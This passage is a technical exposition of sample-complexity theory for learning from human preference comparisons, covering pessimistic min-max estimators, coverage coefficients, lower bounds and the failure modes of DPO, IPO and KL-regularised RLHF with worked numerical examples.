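| Learned policy's score | 0.2975 |
| Learned policy's true lead | 0.2975 |
| Comparator's true lead | 0.3025 |

The suboptimality is 0.005, and step 4 bounds it by 0.3025 − 0.2925 = 0.01. The faulty reward has a root-mean-square error of about 0.2 on the data, so step 5 gives a bound of √2.5 · 0.2, or about 0.32. This bound is much looser because Cauchy-Schwarz uses the total error on the data, and nearly all of that error is on the odd answer, which the comparator never gives.

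### How large ε is

Step 1 shows that the plausible set is large enough to contain the truth. The bound on ε requires that it also not be too large, which follows from a similar argument using the square root of the likelihood ratio. For one comparison, its expected value is

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1 − (p − q)²/2.

Let m be the average of (p − q)² over pairs drawn from the data policy. The expected value for all n records is then at most (1 − m/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nm/2). A reward that predicts different win rates from the true ones therefore falls behind at an exponential rate. Using Markov's inequality and adding up over the class as before, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 every reward r in the class satisfies

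½ · (log-likelihood of r − log-likelihood of r⋆) ≤ log(2N/δ) − nm/2.

A plausible reward's log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of r̂, so it is at most ζ below that of r⋆. Substituting ζ = log(2N/δ) gives m ≤ 3 · log(2N/δ)/n.

This bounds errors in win rates, but the policy's value depends on errors in rewards. The proof converts one into the other by inverting the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope at a reward gap z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), which is smallest at the largest allowed gap, R. The error in the gap is therefore at most κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R) times the error in the win rate, so ε ≤ κ√m. Multiplying by √C gives the bound stated at the start.

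Near a win rate of 50%, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated gap by only 0.04. A gap of 4 corresponds to a win rate of 98.2%, where an error of one point lowers the estimate to 3.55 or raises it to 4.82.

κ can also grow with the length of a task. Zhan and colleagues point out that if every step can add to the reward, the largest gap grows with the number of steps and κ grows exponentially. With ten steps worth up to 1 each, κ is about 22,000.

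### What the bound is worth

In general, the bound is a constant times κ · √(C · log(N/δ)/n). The table uses a constant of 1, C = 4 and log(N/δ) = 20, which is the logarithm's value for about 24 million reward functions and a 5% chance of failure.

| Largest gap R | κ | Bound for 10,000 comparisons | Bound for 1,000,000 | Comparisons needed for a bound of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 207,000 |
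| 2 | 9.5 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 726,000 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 25.6 million |

No policy can fall short of another by more than R, so a bound of 5.1 is vacuous when R = 4. The factor of √3 in the proof makes every bound about 73% larger, raising 0.45 to 0.79.

R = 1 is also a generous assumption, because it means that no response beats another more than 73% of the time, even if one is excellent and the other is gibberish. With R = 4, win rates can reach 98%. However, κ is a worst-case value, computed as if every recorded pair had the largest possible gap. If most recorded pairs are close contests, the comparisons give much better estimates than the bound implies.

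The bound requires more comparisons when the reward model is a neural network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16,000,000) functions, so log N is about 11 million. Even with R = 1 and C = 4, the bound drops below 1 only after more than a billion comparisons. Counting functions this way overstates a network's complexity, since many parameter settings give nearly identical rewards, but the bound is still more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting a real model's error.

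### What greedy learning loses

A greedy learner maximises the fitted reward r̂, so its suboptimality is at most the error in valuing the comparator plus the error in valuing the greedy policy. The first error is at most √C · ε, as before. The second, which the min-max bound does not contain, can be as large as √Ĉ · ε, where Ĉ is the largest density ratio of the greedy policy. Nothing keeps Ĉ small, and if the data policy gives the response the greedy policy chooses only one time in a billion, √Ĉ is over 30,000. In the example above, Ĉ is 200 and the greedy learner's suboptimality relative to the short answer is 1, compared with 0.005 for the min-max learner.

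Zhu and colleagues separate the two learners with a four-response problem that shows how much damage one unlucky label can do. The responses a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All the comparisons are between a₁ and a₂ except one, which is between a₂ and a₃. Every reward function in the class gives a₃ a reward of 0 and gives a₁ the sum of the rewards of a₂ and a₄.

With a probability of about 27%, a₂ wins its only comparison with a₃ and gets a positive fitted reward. This makes a₁ look better than a₄, so the greedy learner picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 relative to a₄. The learner's expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.27 for any number of comparisons. The published theorem gives a weaker bound of 0.1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not help, because they only measure the reward of a₄.

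The pessimistic learner avoids the mistake because it heavily penalizes a₁ and a₂, whose estimated values relative to a₃ depend on a single label. It can also estimate a₄'s value accurately from the other comparisons, even though a₄ never appears in the data. The density ratio of a₄ is infinite, so the finite-class bound does not apply to it, and Zhu and colleagues need a feature-based coverage coefficient. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) uses a similar example, in which a rare, bad response wins by chance, to show that DPO and IPO can fail too.

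Greedy learning can work if the data also cover the alternatives. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a greedy rule when people compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. The data must cover the states the optimal policy visits and, in effect, every action available there. The proof also assumes that near-ties between the best action and others are rare, and the bound grows with the number of actions.

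### Limiting the density ratio directly

Another way to control the greedy policy's error is to forbid policies with large density ratios. The learner fixes C in advance and maximises r̂ only over policies whose ratio never exceeds C. This method has no inner minimum, and the learner could have chosen any comparator that meets the limit.

The suboptimality is then at most the average error in the reward gap between a response from the comparator and one from the learned policy. To compute this average with both responses drawn from π_data, we weight each pair by the product of two density ratios. The average square of this product is at most C², so Cauchy-Schwarz gives a bound of C · ε. Comparing each policy with π_data separately gives 2√C · ε, which is smaller once C exceeds 4. This second bound is only twice the min-max bound, so a slower rate is not the main disadvantage of limiting the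 ratio.

The disadvantage, as with the regret form, is that the learner has to know C and π_data(y | x). In the three-response example, the faulty fit leads to very different results depending on the limit:

| Limit on the density ratio | True reward of the learned policy |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.895 |
| 2.5 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0 |

A limit of 2 rules out always giving the short answer. A limit of 100 lets the odd answer take half the probability, and the resulting policy does worse than the data policy, which earns about 0.70. The min-max learner earns 0.995 without taking C as an input. If ε = 0.05 and the best policies with ratios of 4 and 100 earn 0.8 and 0.9, the min-max policy earns at least 0.7, the larger of 0.8 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.5.

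### What the proof assumes

Step 2 holds only if the true reward is in the class. If it isn't, the learned policy's true lead can be lower than its score. More data does not fix this, because as n grows, the plausible set shrinks around the best-fitting wrong reward, and the min-max learner behaves more and more like a greedy learner with that reward.

The labels have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, or at least a known formula that relates win rates to reward gaps. Suppose people choose at random a fifth of the time and the learner does not account for this. It would then estimate a reward gap of 2 as 1.42 and a gap of 4 as 2.05. A policy that gains 4 on 60% of prompts and nothing on the rest averages 2.4, while one that gains 2 on every prompt averages 2. The learner would estimate these averages as 1.23 and 1.42, so it would rank the policies in the wrong order even with unlimited data.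 If preferences are cyclic, there is no true reward for the set to contain.

The records must also be independent of each other. If one person labels thousands of pairs and misunderstands the instructions, those mistakes are correlated, and the data provide less evidence than n independent records would. New prompts must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, because the proof doesn't bound reward errors on other kinds of prompt.

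Step 3 assumes exact optimisation over a set of policies that includes the comparator. If the learner's search returns a policy that scores τ below the highest score, the bound increases by τ. If the inner search misses the worst reward and overestimates scores by up to ν, the bound increases by a further ν. Neither error shrinks with more comparisons. In practice, gradient training of two neural networks does not guarantee that τ and ν are small.

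An imperfect likelihood fit does less harm. If the fitted reward's log-likelihood is α below the maximum, the plausible set becomes larger but still contains r⋆. This adds α to the 3 · log(2N/δ) in the bound on m, and dividing by n makes the added α negligible for large datasets.

### The published theorems

The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues has the same form as the finite-class bound, with an unspecified constant in place of 3. It covers infinite classes by replacing the number of functions with the bracketing number. The upper ends of the brackets can sum to slightly more than 1, so the expected likelihood ratio in step 1 can also exceed 1, but it is at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. The theorem also allows any increasing formula for win rates, with κ defined as one over the formula's smallest slope.

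Zhan and colleagues replace √C with the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, of the error in valuing the comparator to the root-mean-square error on the data. When the baseline is the data policy, this ratio is at most √C and can be much smaller. If the comparator is also the data policy, the ratio is zero, whereas √C · ε is still ε. The finite-class proof also gives zero in this case if each error is measured relative to its average over the data policy for that prompt, which improves √C to √((C − 1)/2). At C = 4, the factor falls from 2 to about 1.22.

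For linear rewards, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues replaces log N with the number of features d. It replaces √C with the length of the comparator's average feature vector, measured from the baseline and scaled by how well the recorded pairs cover each direction. Their printed bound understates 1/γ, the factor that comes from inverting the sigmoid. Each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. The proof uses 2LB in the formula for γ, but the lemma is stated with LB. At LB = 3, using 2LB instead of LB raises 1/γ from about 22 to about 405. Zhan and colleagues use the larger value when they compare the two results.

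Zhu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear rewards by bounding the error in the parameters. Their bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave removing this term as an open problem. Zhan and colleagues avoid it by bounding errors in reward gaps directly, since very different parameters can produce the same gaps.

For a penalised version of the estimator, Rashidinejad and Tian prove a bound that also shrinks as 1/√n but contains the squares of the coverage coefficient and of 1 + e^R. The squared coverage coefficient comes from fixing the penalty's weight in advance. A reward with error ε on the data can distort the comparator's value by √C · ε, while the penalty for its poor fit grows as ε². The largest distortion after subtracting the penalty is therefore proportional to C. Adjusting the weight to suit the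 comparator would bring this back to √C, but that requires knowing C.

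## How coverage is measured and what no method can beat

In the bound √C · ε, C is the largest density ratio, the crudest of several coverage coefficients. A finer coefficient can be far smaller for the same policy, which improves the guarantee without changing the estimator. Lower bounds, which hold for every possible method, show how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

### Four coefficients and their order

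With the data policy as the baseline, the coefficients run from crudest to finest as follows.

- The largest density ratio, C_max, is the smallest constant C that the comparator satisfies.
- The average density ratio, C_avg, is the mean ratio over responses drawn from the comparator.
- The error-transfer ratio T is the coefficient in the main theorem of Zhan and colleagues: the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, of the error in the comparator's lead to the root-mean-square error on the data.
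- The feature coefficient applies to linear rewards. It is √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), the square root in the linear estimator's uncertainty penalty, computed for the comparator with λ = 0. It equals T when the class allows errors in every direction of feature space.

By the definition of T, the min-max learner's suboptimality is at most T · ε. If the class contains every possible reward function, T equals √((C_avg − 1)/2). A smaller class cannot raise T, so T² ≤ (C_avg − 1)/2 ≤ (C_max − 1)/2 for any class.

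These numbers can differ enormously. Suppose half of the data policy's answers to a question are correct, and the correct answers are spread evenly over a million phrasings. Suppose also that the reward depends only on correctness, so there is one feature, equal to 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest.

| Comparator | C_max | C_avg | T, any reward function | T, one feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
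| A random correct phrasing | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One fixed correct phrasing 1% of the time, otherwise a random one | 20,002 | 202 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Always the same correct phrasing | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 |

With one feature, all three comparators are equally well covered because they always answer correctly. Without that restriction, the last comparator needs two million times as many comparisons as the first for the same bound. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that people like every correct phrasing equally. If they dislike the fixed phrasing, the true reward is outside the class and the guarantee no longer applies.

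The gap is even larger in the four-response problem on which the greedy learner keeps losing, where the best response, a₄, has an infinite density ratio. With a₃ as the baseline, the two unknown weights are the rewards of a₂ and a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 measure the weight of a₄ and one measures the weight of a₂. The feature coefficient is √(n/(n − 1)) for a₄, which is close to 1, but √n for a₂ and slightly more for a₁. The radius of the plausible set shrinks as 1/√n, so the pessimistic penalty on a₄ approaches zero as n grows, while the penalties on a₁ and a₂ do not.

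### Why long responses are hard to cover

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio of a response is the product of the token ratios. If a comparator makes each token of a 200-token response 1.01 times as likely as the data policy does, the ratio for the response is about 7. At 1.1 times per token, it is about 190 million. The bound based on C_max requires a number of comparisons proportional to C_max, so a 10% increase in the probability of every token makes that number impractically large.

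C_avg is at least e^KL, because the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the data policy has an average ratio of at least 22,000, even though 10 is only 0.05 per token over 200 tokens. Picking the best of 64 responses from the data policy gives a ratio of at most 64 at any length. Bounded-ratio comparators with a moderate C can therefore select among responses the data policy already writes, but they can't depart from it much at every token. T need not grow with length in this way if the reward depends on a few features of the whole response.

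In some tasks, different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches the same position by two routes. Coverage can then be measured one step at a time, by comparing how often the comparator and the data policy take a given action in a given state. Zhan and colleagues show that this per-step coefficient, which is common in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, can equal C while the ratio for whole trajectories is C^H, where H is the number of steps.

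Bounding the smaller, per-step coefficient is not enough when people compare whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for any per-step coefficient C > 1 and at least two steps, every learner has an expected suboptimality of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1) on some problem. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons.

For example, in a two-step task, the learner chooses a or b at each step, and the second state does not record the first choice. Half the trajectories in the data are ab and half are ba. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the comparator aa has a per-step coefficient of 2, even though aa never appears in the data.

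Comparing the trajectories ab and ba shows only whether a's advantage over b is larger at the first step or the second. If the two trajectories win equally often, a might be better than b at both steps or worse at both, and no number of these comparisons can show which. If people scored each step separately, the same trajectories would be enough to tell.

The per-step measure has no advantage for language models. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, so at the last token the per-step ratio equals the ratio for the whole response.

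### Lower bounds for every offline method

Zhan and colleagues also prove that the dependence on the largest ratio for whole trajectories is necessary in the worst case. For every learner, there is a problem with a largest ratio of at most C on which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times √((C − 1)/n), once n is large. The bound also covers single-step problems, so it applies to whole responses.

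If the comparator always gives a response that makes up 1/C of the data, only about 2n/C of the n comparisons involve it. These comparisons determine its reward to within roughly √(C/n), so a learner can't reliably choose between it and a well-measured alternative whose reward is that close. The min-max guarantee matches this rate in C and n.

For linear rewards with d features, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar limit. If the feature coefficient of the optimal policy can be as large as Λ, every method has a suboptimality of at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) on some problem, provided n is at least a multiple of dΛ². The upper bound for their pessimistic learner has the same dependence on Λ, d and n, but also contains a factor of 1/γ from inverting the sigmoid. The lower bound lacks this factor, so it doesn't rule out a better method that avoids it. Zhou and colleagues note that the factor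 appears in nearly all existing results on learning from preferences.

A more recent lower bound limits how accurately an offline method can recover the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient C, the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the features of the target policy's responses vary at most C times as much as those of the sampling policy's. C never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be much smaller.

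The hard problem has one prompt and d responses, each with its own weight. The target policy is nearly uniform, but the sampling policy raises the weight of one response by R, which makes all the others rare. With d = 10 and R = 5, the favoured response makes up 94% of the data and each of the others about 0.6%. Ten thousand pairs contain each rare response about 127 times, compared with 2,000 under uniform sampling.

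In this construction, C is of order e^R. For any estimator that uses n offline pairs, there is a target policy for which, up to constants:

- the expected total absolute error in the d weights is at least d · √(C/n);
- the expected KL divergence of the learned policy from the target is at least the smaller of C/n and 1/d².

The total error grows with d because there are d weights to estimate, each with an error of about √(C/n). In the KL divergence, each weight's squared error counts in proportion to its response's probability, about 1/d, so the dimension cancels. Kim and colleagues also measure the error in other norms, where the bound becomes √(dC/n), but C itself contains a factor of 1/d, so the dimension cancels again.

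This result limits how well a method can estimate the target policy, but not how much reward it can get, since a policy can differ from the target and still get nearly as much reward. It applies to DPO as well as to min-max estimators, because it assumes only that all the method's pairs come from a fixed policy. If another model supplied the responses, that model's coverage replaces C. A learner that can collect new comparisons can do better than the bound, because a first batch of roughly C pairs is enough to move it to a policy that covers the target better.

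### Faster rates for a KL-regularised target

The bounds on reward suboptimality above shrink as 1/√n. The error can shrink as 1/n if the learned policy is compared with an easier target, the optimal policy π_β of the KL-regularised objective, and suboptimality is measured as the shortfall in that whole objective, including the KL term. The results below mostly assume that the reference policy also produced the data.

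For each prompt, the regularised objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_β), as in the first step of the DPO derivation. Near its minimum, a KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so small errors reduce the objective very little, and doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Take β = 1, two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and a true reward gap of 1. A learner that estimates the gap as 1.1 loses about 0.00095, and one that estimates it as 1.2 loses about 0.0037.

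*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general bound. The regularised suboptimality is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the learned one and π_β. Squared errors shrink as 1/n. Earlier analyses bounded the average error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√n, so they found no statistical benefit from the KL term.

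The remaining difficulty is controlling the squared error under that in-between policy, which depends on the learned reward. The 2024 method needs two rounds of data collection, so it isn't purely offline:

1. Collect enough comparisons from the reference policy to estimate every reward to within β. This takes a number proportional to D²/β², where D² measures how far errors on the data can grow on any single response.
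2. Train an intermediate policy on them and collect comparisons of its responses. To reach a suboptimality of τ, the second round takes a number proportional to 1/(βτ), with no coverage factor.

Both rounds also carry the usual exponential factor for Bradley-Terry labels.

Pessimism removes the need for a second round. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward so that, with high probability, the penalized reward never exceeds the true one. Moving from π_β to the learned policy then shifts probability away from the responses that the penalized reward underrates most. The average squared error is therefore largest under π_β, so the data need to cover only π_β. The bound is proportional to D²_β · log N/(βn), where N measures the size of the reward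 class and D²_β is the average over π_β of the single-response version of D². They first analyse data with numerical rewards, then extend the method to Bradley-Terry comparisons with similar rates.

The paper's lower bound has the same form but uses the largest density ratio in place of D²_β. The two coefficients can differ greatly. For example, the data policy π_β has a density ratio of 1, but with an unrestricted reward class its D²_β equals the number of prompt-response pairs, because D²_β takes the worst error at each response separately.

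Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the question for S prompts, A responses and observed rewards. Let M = S · A · C, where C is the largest density ratio of π_β. The best achievable worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

- M/(βn) if β is at least about √(M/n);
- √(M/n) if β is smaller.

With M = 100 and 10,000 records, the switch occurs at β = 0.1. With a million records, the rate is 0.001 at β = 0.1 and 0.01 when β is very small. A small β makes π_β nearly deterministic, so an error of ordinary size can make the learner favour the wrong response, as it would without regularisation.

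Greedy learning can also reach a 1/n rate, but with a large factor in the bound. For preference data, Ji and colleagues list a bound from Wu and colleagues (2025) of order e^(1/β) · log N/(βn). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, e^(1/β) is also the largest density ratio that any policy trained on this objective can have. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.

The guarantee also depends on the penalty. For the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives a 1/n rate when the data cover only the target. Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtain 1/n with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism for penalties built from a strongly convex function of the density ratio, a class that excludes the usual KL penalty. Under such a penalty, the density ratio changes at most linearly with reward errors,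 so the loss depends on the average squared error under the data policy, which can be bounded directly from the data.

None of this beats the 1/√n limit for true reward. A comparator's true reward exceeds the learned policy's by at most the regularised suboptimality plus β times the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.1 and a divergence of 3, the second term is 0.3, and more data doesn't reduce it. Lowering β does, but it increases the bound on the first term, M/(βn). Even if coverage stayed the same as β changed, the smallest possible sum of M/(βn) and β · KL would be 2√(M · KL/n), which still shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

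### Private and corrupted labels

Preferences can reveal personal information, so a system may randomise each label before the learner receives it. In randomised response, the reported label is the true label with probability q and the opposite label otherwise. Zhou and colleagues analyse this for linear rewards. Their learner is given q and replaces a reported label z, which is 0 or 1, with (z + q − 1)/(2q − 1). On average, the corrected label equals the true label. At q = 0.75, a reported 1 becomes 1.5 and a reported 0 becomes −0.5.

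The correction also magnifies random noise by c = 1/(2q − 1), so the 1/√n term in the bound grows by a factor of c and the number of comparisons needed grows by c²:

| Chance that a label is true | c | Comparisons needed, relative to true labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 2 | 4 times |
| 60% | 5 | 25 times |

The first row also applies to people who choose at random a fifth of the time, provided the learner knows they do. Zhou and colleagues state that an earlier lower bound shows the factor c is unavoidable.

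Deliberate corruption does more lasting damage. In their model, an adversary inspects the whole dataset and sets up to a fraction α of the labels to any value. If the corruption comes before the randomisation, the pessimistic learner's suboptimality is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(√(dK)/γ) · ( √α + c · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) ).

K is another coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the squared feature differences between the comparator's and the baseline's responses to those between recorded responses. The factor √d next to K looks avoidable, because the bound depends on an average feature difference, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

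The √α term does not shrink with more data. If 1% of the labels are corrupted, √α is 0.1, which is then multiplied by the other factors, including 1/γ, which is at least 4. Halving the term requires removing three quarters of the corrupted labels.

If the adversary acts after the randomisation, √α becomes c · √α. At q = 0.75, changing a reported 0 to a 1 moves the corrected label from −0.5 to 1.5, a change of 2. Changing the true label before randomisation moves the average corrected label by only 1, because the randomisation dilutes false labels as much as true ones. Zhou and colleagues also report a difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT2-large, a small language model. They suspect the extra factor for the later attack could be √c instead of c.

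If the recorded pairs vary in every direction of feature space, the corruption term changes from order √α to order α/ξ, where ξ is the smallest variance in any direction. When feature differences have length at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d. With 1,000 features and 1% of labels corrupted, α/ξ is therefore at least 10, so the linear dependence on α helps only when there are few features or very few corrupted labels.

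## How DPO and IPO compare with the min-max guarantee

When DPO or IPO performs badly, either the comparisons contain too little information for any method to do better, or the loss makes poor use of them. The min-max estimator helps distinguish these explanations. With the same comparisons and an equivalent reward class, it comes within √C · ε of every policy whose density ratio is at most C. If DPO does far worse than one of those policies, the comparisons contained enough information to do better, so the problem is DPO's loss.

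An equivalent class exists because every policy encodes an implicit reward. The comparison covers information but not computation, so a developer who chooses DPO may be accepting a larger error to get an algorithm that can be run in practice.

### Losses that ignore unseen responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO can both fail when the data leave out some responses. Their construction has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c. Suppose the reference policy, which also supplies the data, gives a and b with probability 1/2 each and never gives c.

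IPO's loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of π(a) to π(b). If a wins 80% of its comparisons with b and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when a is about 20 times as likely as b. All three policies below meet that condition, so they all minimize the loss. The last column assumes true rewards of 1.39 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c.

| Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | True reward |
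| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.953 | 0.047 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

The data policy earns 0.69, so the last two policies are worse than no training at all. More comparisons of a and b would not help, because they only measure the ratio more exactly. (Song and colleagues print the optimal log-ratio as p/β, where p is a's win rate. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives (p − ½)/β, but the argument only needs the ratio to be fixed.)

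The min-max learner avoids c on the same data. No comparison involves c, so its worst-case reward is as low as the reward class allows, and putting any probability on c lowers a policy's score. Once the data show that a is better than b, the learner always chooses a and gets a reward of 1.39. This policy has a density ratio of only 2.

DPO has the same weakness, since its loss also depends only on the ratio of π(a) to π(b). Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under a favourable assumption. They assume that the normalised implicit reward matches the true reward on the data, not just the differences between rewards, with a root-mean-square error of s. To construct the failing policy, they take the optimal KL-regularised policy, multiply the probabilities of a and b by e^(−s/β), and give the rest to c. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves about 10% of their probability to c, and an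 error of 0.1 moves 63%.

The measure of failure is the KL-regularised objective, which is minus infinity for any policy that gives c, because the reference policy never does. The infinity is somewhat artificial, since language models give every text some probability, but the problem remains if the reference policy gives c one time in a billion. A million comparisons would then have only a 0.2% chance of containing c. A policy that gives c 99% of the time has a KL divergence of about 20, which lowers the objective by 2 at β = 0.1, and its true reward is as low as before.

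These existence proofs show that bad policies can minimise the loss, but gradient training might still find a good one. Song and colleagues therefore ran a small simulation with 500 responses, each with an independent parameter, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. In a second simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features. The comparisons covered 50 of the responses, excluding the best one, but determined the weights of all 16 features. DPO and a method that first fitted a reward both correctly raised the best response's probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The data covered the best response through its features, as in the four-response problem where the best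 response never appears.

### What DPO needs that RLHF does not

Song and colleagues show that if the data cover every policy, DPO's shortfall in the regularised objective is at most a constant times C_all · s, where C_all is the largest density ratio of any policy. For RLHF, they replace C_all with the largest density ratio among policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference policy, where R′ is the largest absolute value the reward model can output.

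RLHF gets the smaller coefficient because it samples responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so the penalty rises if the policy starts giving c. DPO's loss involves only recorded responses, so it controls the divergence only where there are data. RLHF's smaller coefficient also depends on the reward model being bounded. An infinite reward for c would make RLHF fail in the same way, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

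Song and colleagues also tried adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), samples responses from the current policy and penalises their KL divergence from the reference policy. It needs no new human labels and no reward model. They compared it with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
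| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The improvement supports Song and colleagues' explanation of DPO's weakness, but HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO. They suggest that a separately learned reward may also generalise better. Even a divergence of 27 implies an average density ratio, relative to the reference policy, of at least e^27, or about 500 billion. These policies are far outside the set of comparators whose density ratios are bounded by a moderate C, so a guarantee stated in density ratios cannot explain how well they work.

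DPO can be more accurate than RLHF in some settings, even though RLHF has the better coverage requirements. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods for linear rewards and for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the normaliser. With exact optimisation, the error from having only n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. If both are 100 and n is 10,000, DPO has the smaller rate when β is above 0.1. If the policy needs many more features than the reward, RLHF has the advantage until n is much larger. They also find that when the reward class does not contain the true reward, RLHF has a constant extra error, while DPO's error can still shrink if β is tuned to the sample size. Rates stated only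 in terms of n, β and dimension do not show how either method performs when coverage is poor.

### Why a KL penalty allows large density ratios

Keeping the KL divergence small does not give RLHF the min-max guarantee. A policy with a divergence of 5 can assign half its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in 88,000 times, a density ratio of 44,000. The divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of this ratio, which is only about 11.

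The same thing follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) before normalising. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the density ratio can therefore approach e^(R/β) when a response with reward near R is very rare under the reference policy and nearly all other responses have rewards near 0. For R = 1, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this limit from about 22,000 to 485 million.

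A pessimistic penalty should grow as fast as the possible error in the reward. In the min-max proof, the bound on that error grows as the square root of the density ratio, so raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 makes the bound ten times as large. A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio, which only doubles, so a penalty strong enough at a ratio of 100 can be much too weak at 10,000.

For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-regularised RLHF cannot achieve the single-policy guarantee that Zhan and colleagues obtain through explicit pessimism. Huang and colleagues support the conjecture with an example and propose replacing the KL penalty with one that grows much faster.

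### An example with one safe response

The example has one prompt, n comparisons and two candidate reward functions. The reference policy supplies the data.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Rival reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare A | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common bad | the remainder | 0 | 0 |

No method can reliably find Rare A, because its density ratio is 2n. But a method should be able to compete with a policy that always gives the safe response, whose ratio is 2.

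With a probability of about 13.5%, neither rare response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and a learner that picks one of them may pick the rival. DPO, with the policy class that corresponds to these two rewards, returns the KL-regularised optimum for the reward it picked. With 1,000 comparisons and the wrong pick, the results are:

| β | Probability of the safe response | Probability of Rare B | Shortfall against always giving the safe response |
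| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 0.072 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.145 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

At small β, the policy follows the wrong reward. At large β, it stays close to the reference policy and keeps giving the common bad response. Exact RLHF with the same two rewards would return the same policies.

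The min-max learner keeps both rewards in its plausible set. The highest reward any policy can guarantee under both is 0.5, and always giving the safe response achieves it. Any highest-scoring policy the learner chooses has a true reward of at least 0.5, so it has no shortfall.

Huang and colleagues show that for any β up to 1/(2 log n), DPO's shortfall stays above a positive constant however large n is. This threshold is 0.072 for a thousand comparisons and 0.036 for a million. On this one prompt, raising β to 1/log n, which is the 0.145 in the table, reduces the shortfall to about 1/√n. But Huang and colleagues argue that larger values cause too much bias in general, and they use a more elaborate construction to extend the lower bound to every β. According to their analysis, DPO converges exponentially more slowly than their own method even at its best β.

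Adding a second prompt shows why tuning β does not solve the problem. Suppose the second prompt has two equally common responses whose rewards differ by 1/log n. A policy that always gives the better one has a density ratio of 2. If β is above 1/(2 log n), a KL-regularised policy gives the worse one at least 12% of the time, even if it is computed from the exact rewards. It therefore loses at least 0.12/log n on this prompt. A smaller β would reduce that loss but cause the large failure on the first prompt.

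Suppose each prompt comes up half the time. Whenever the learner picks the wrong reward on the first prompt, the shortfall is at least about 0.06/log n for every β. Getting this bound below 0.001 would take around 10^26 comparisons, whereas an error of 1/√n falls to 0.001 after a million.

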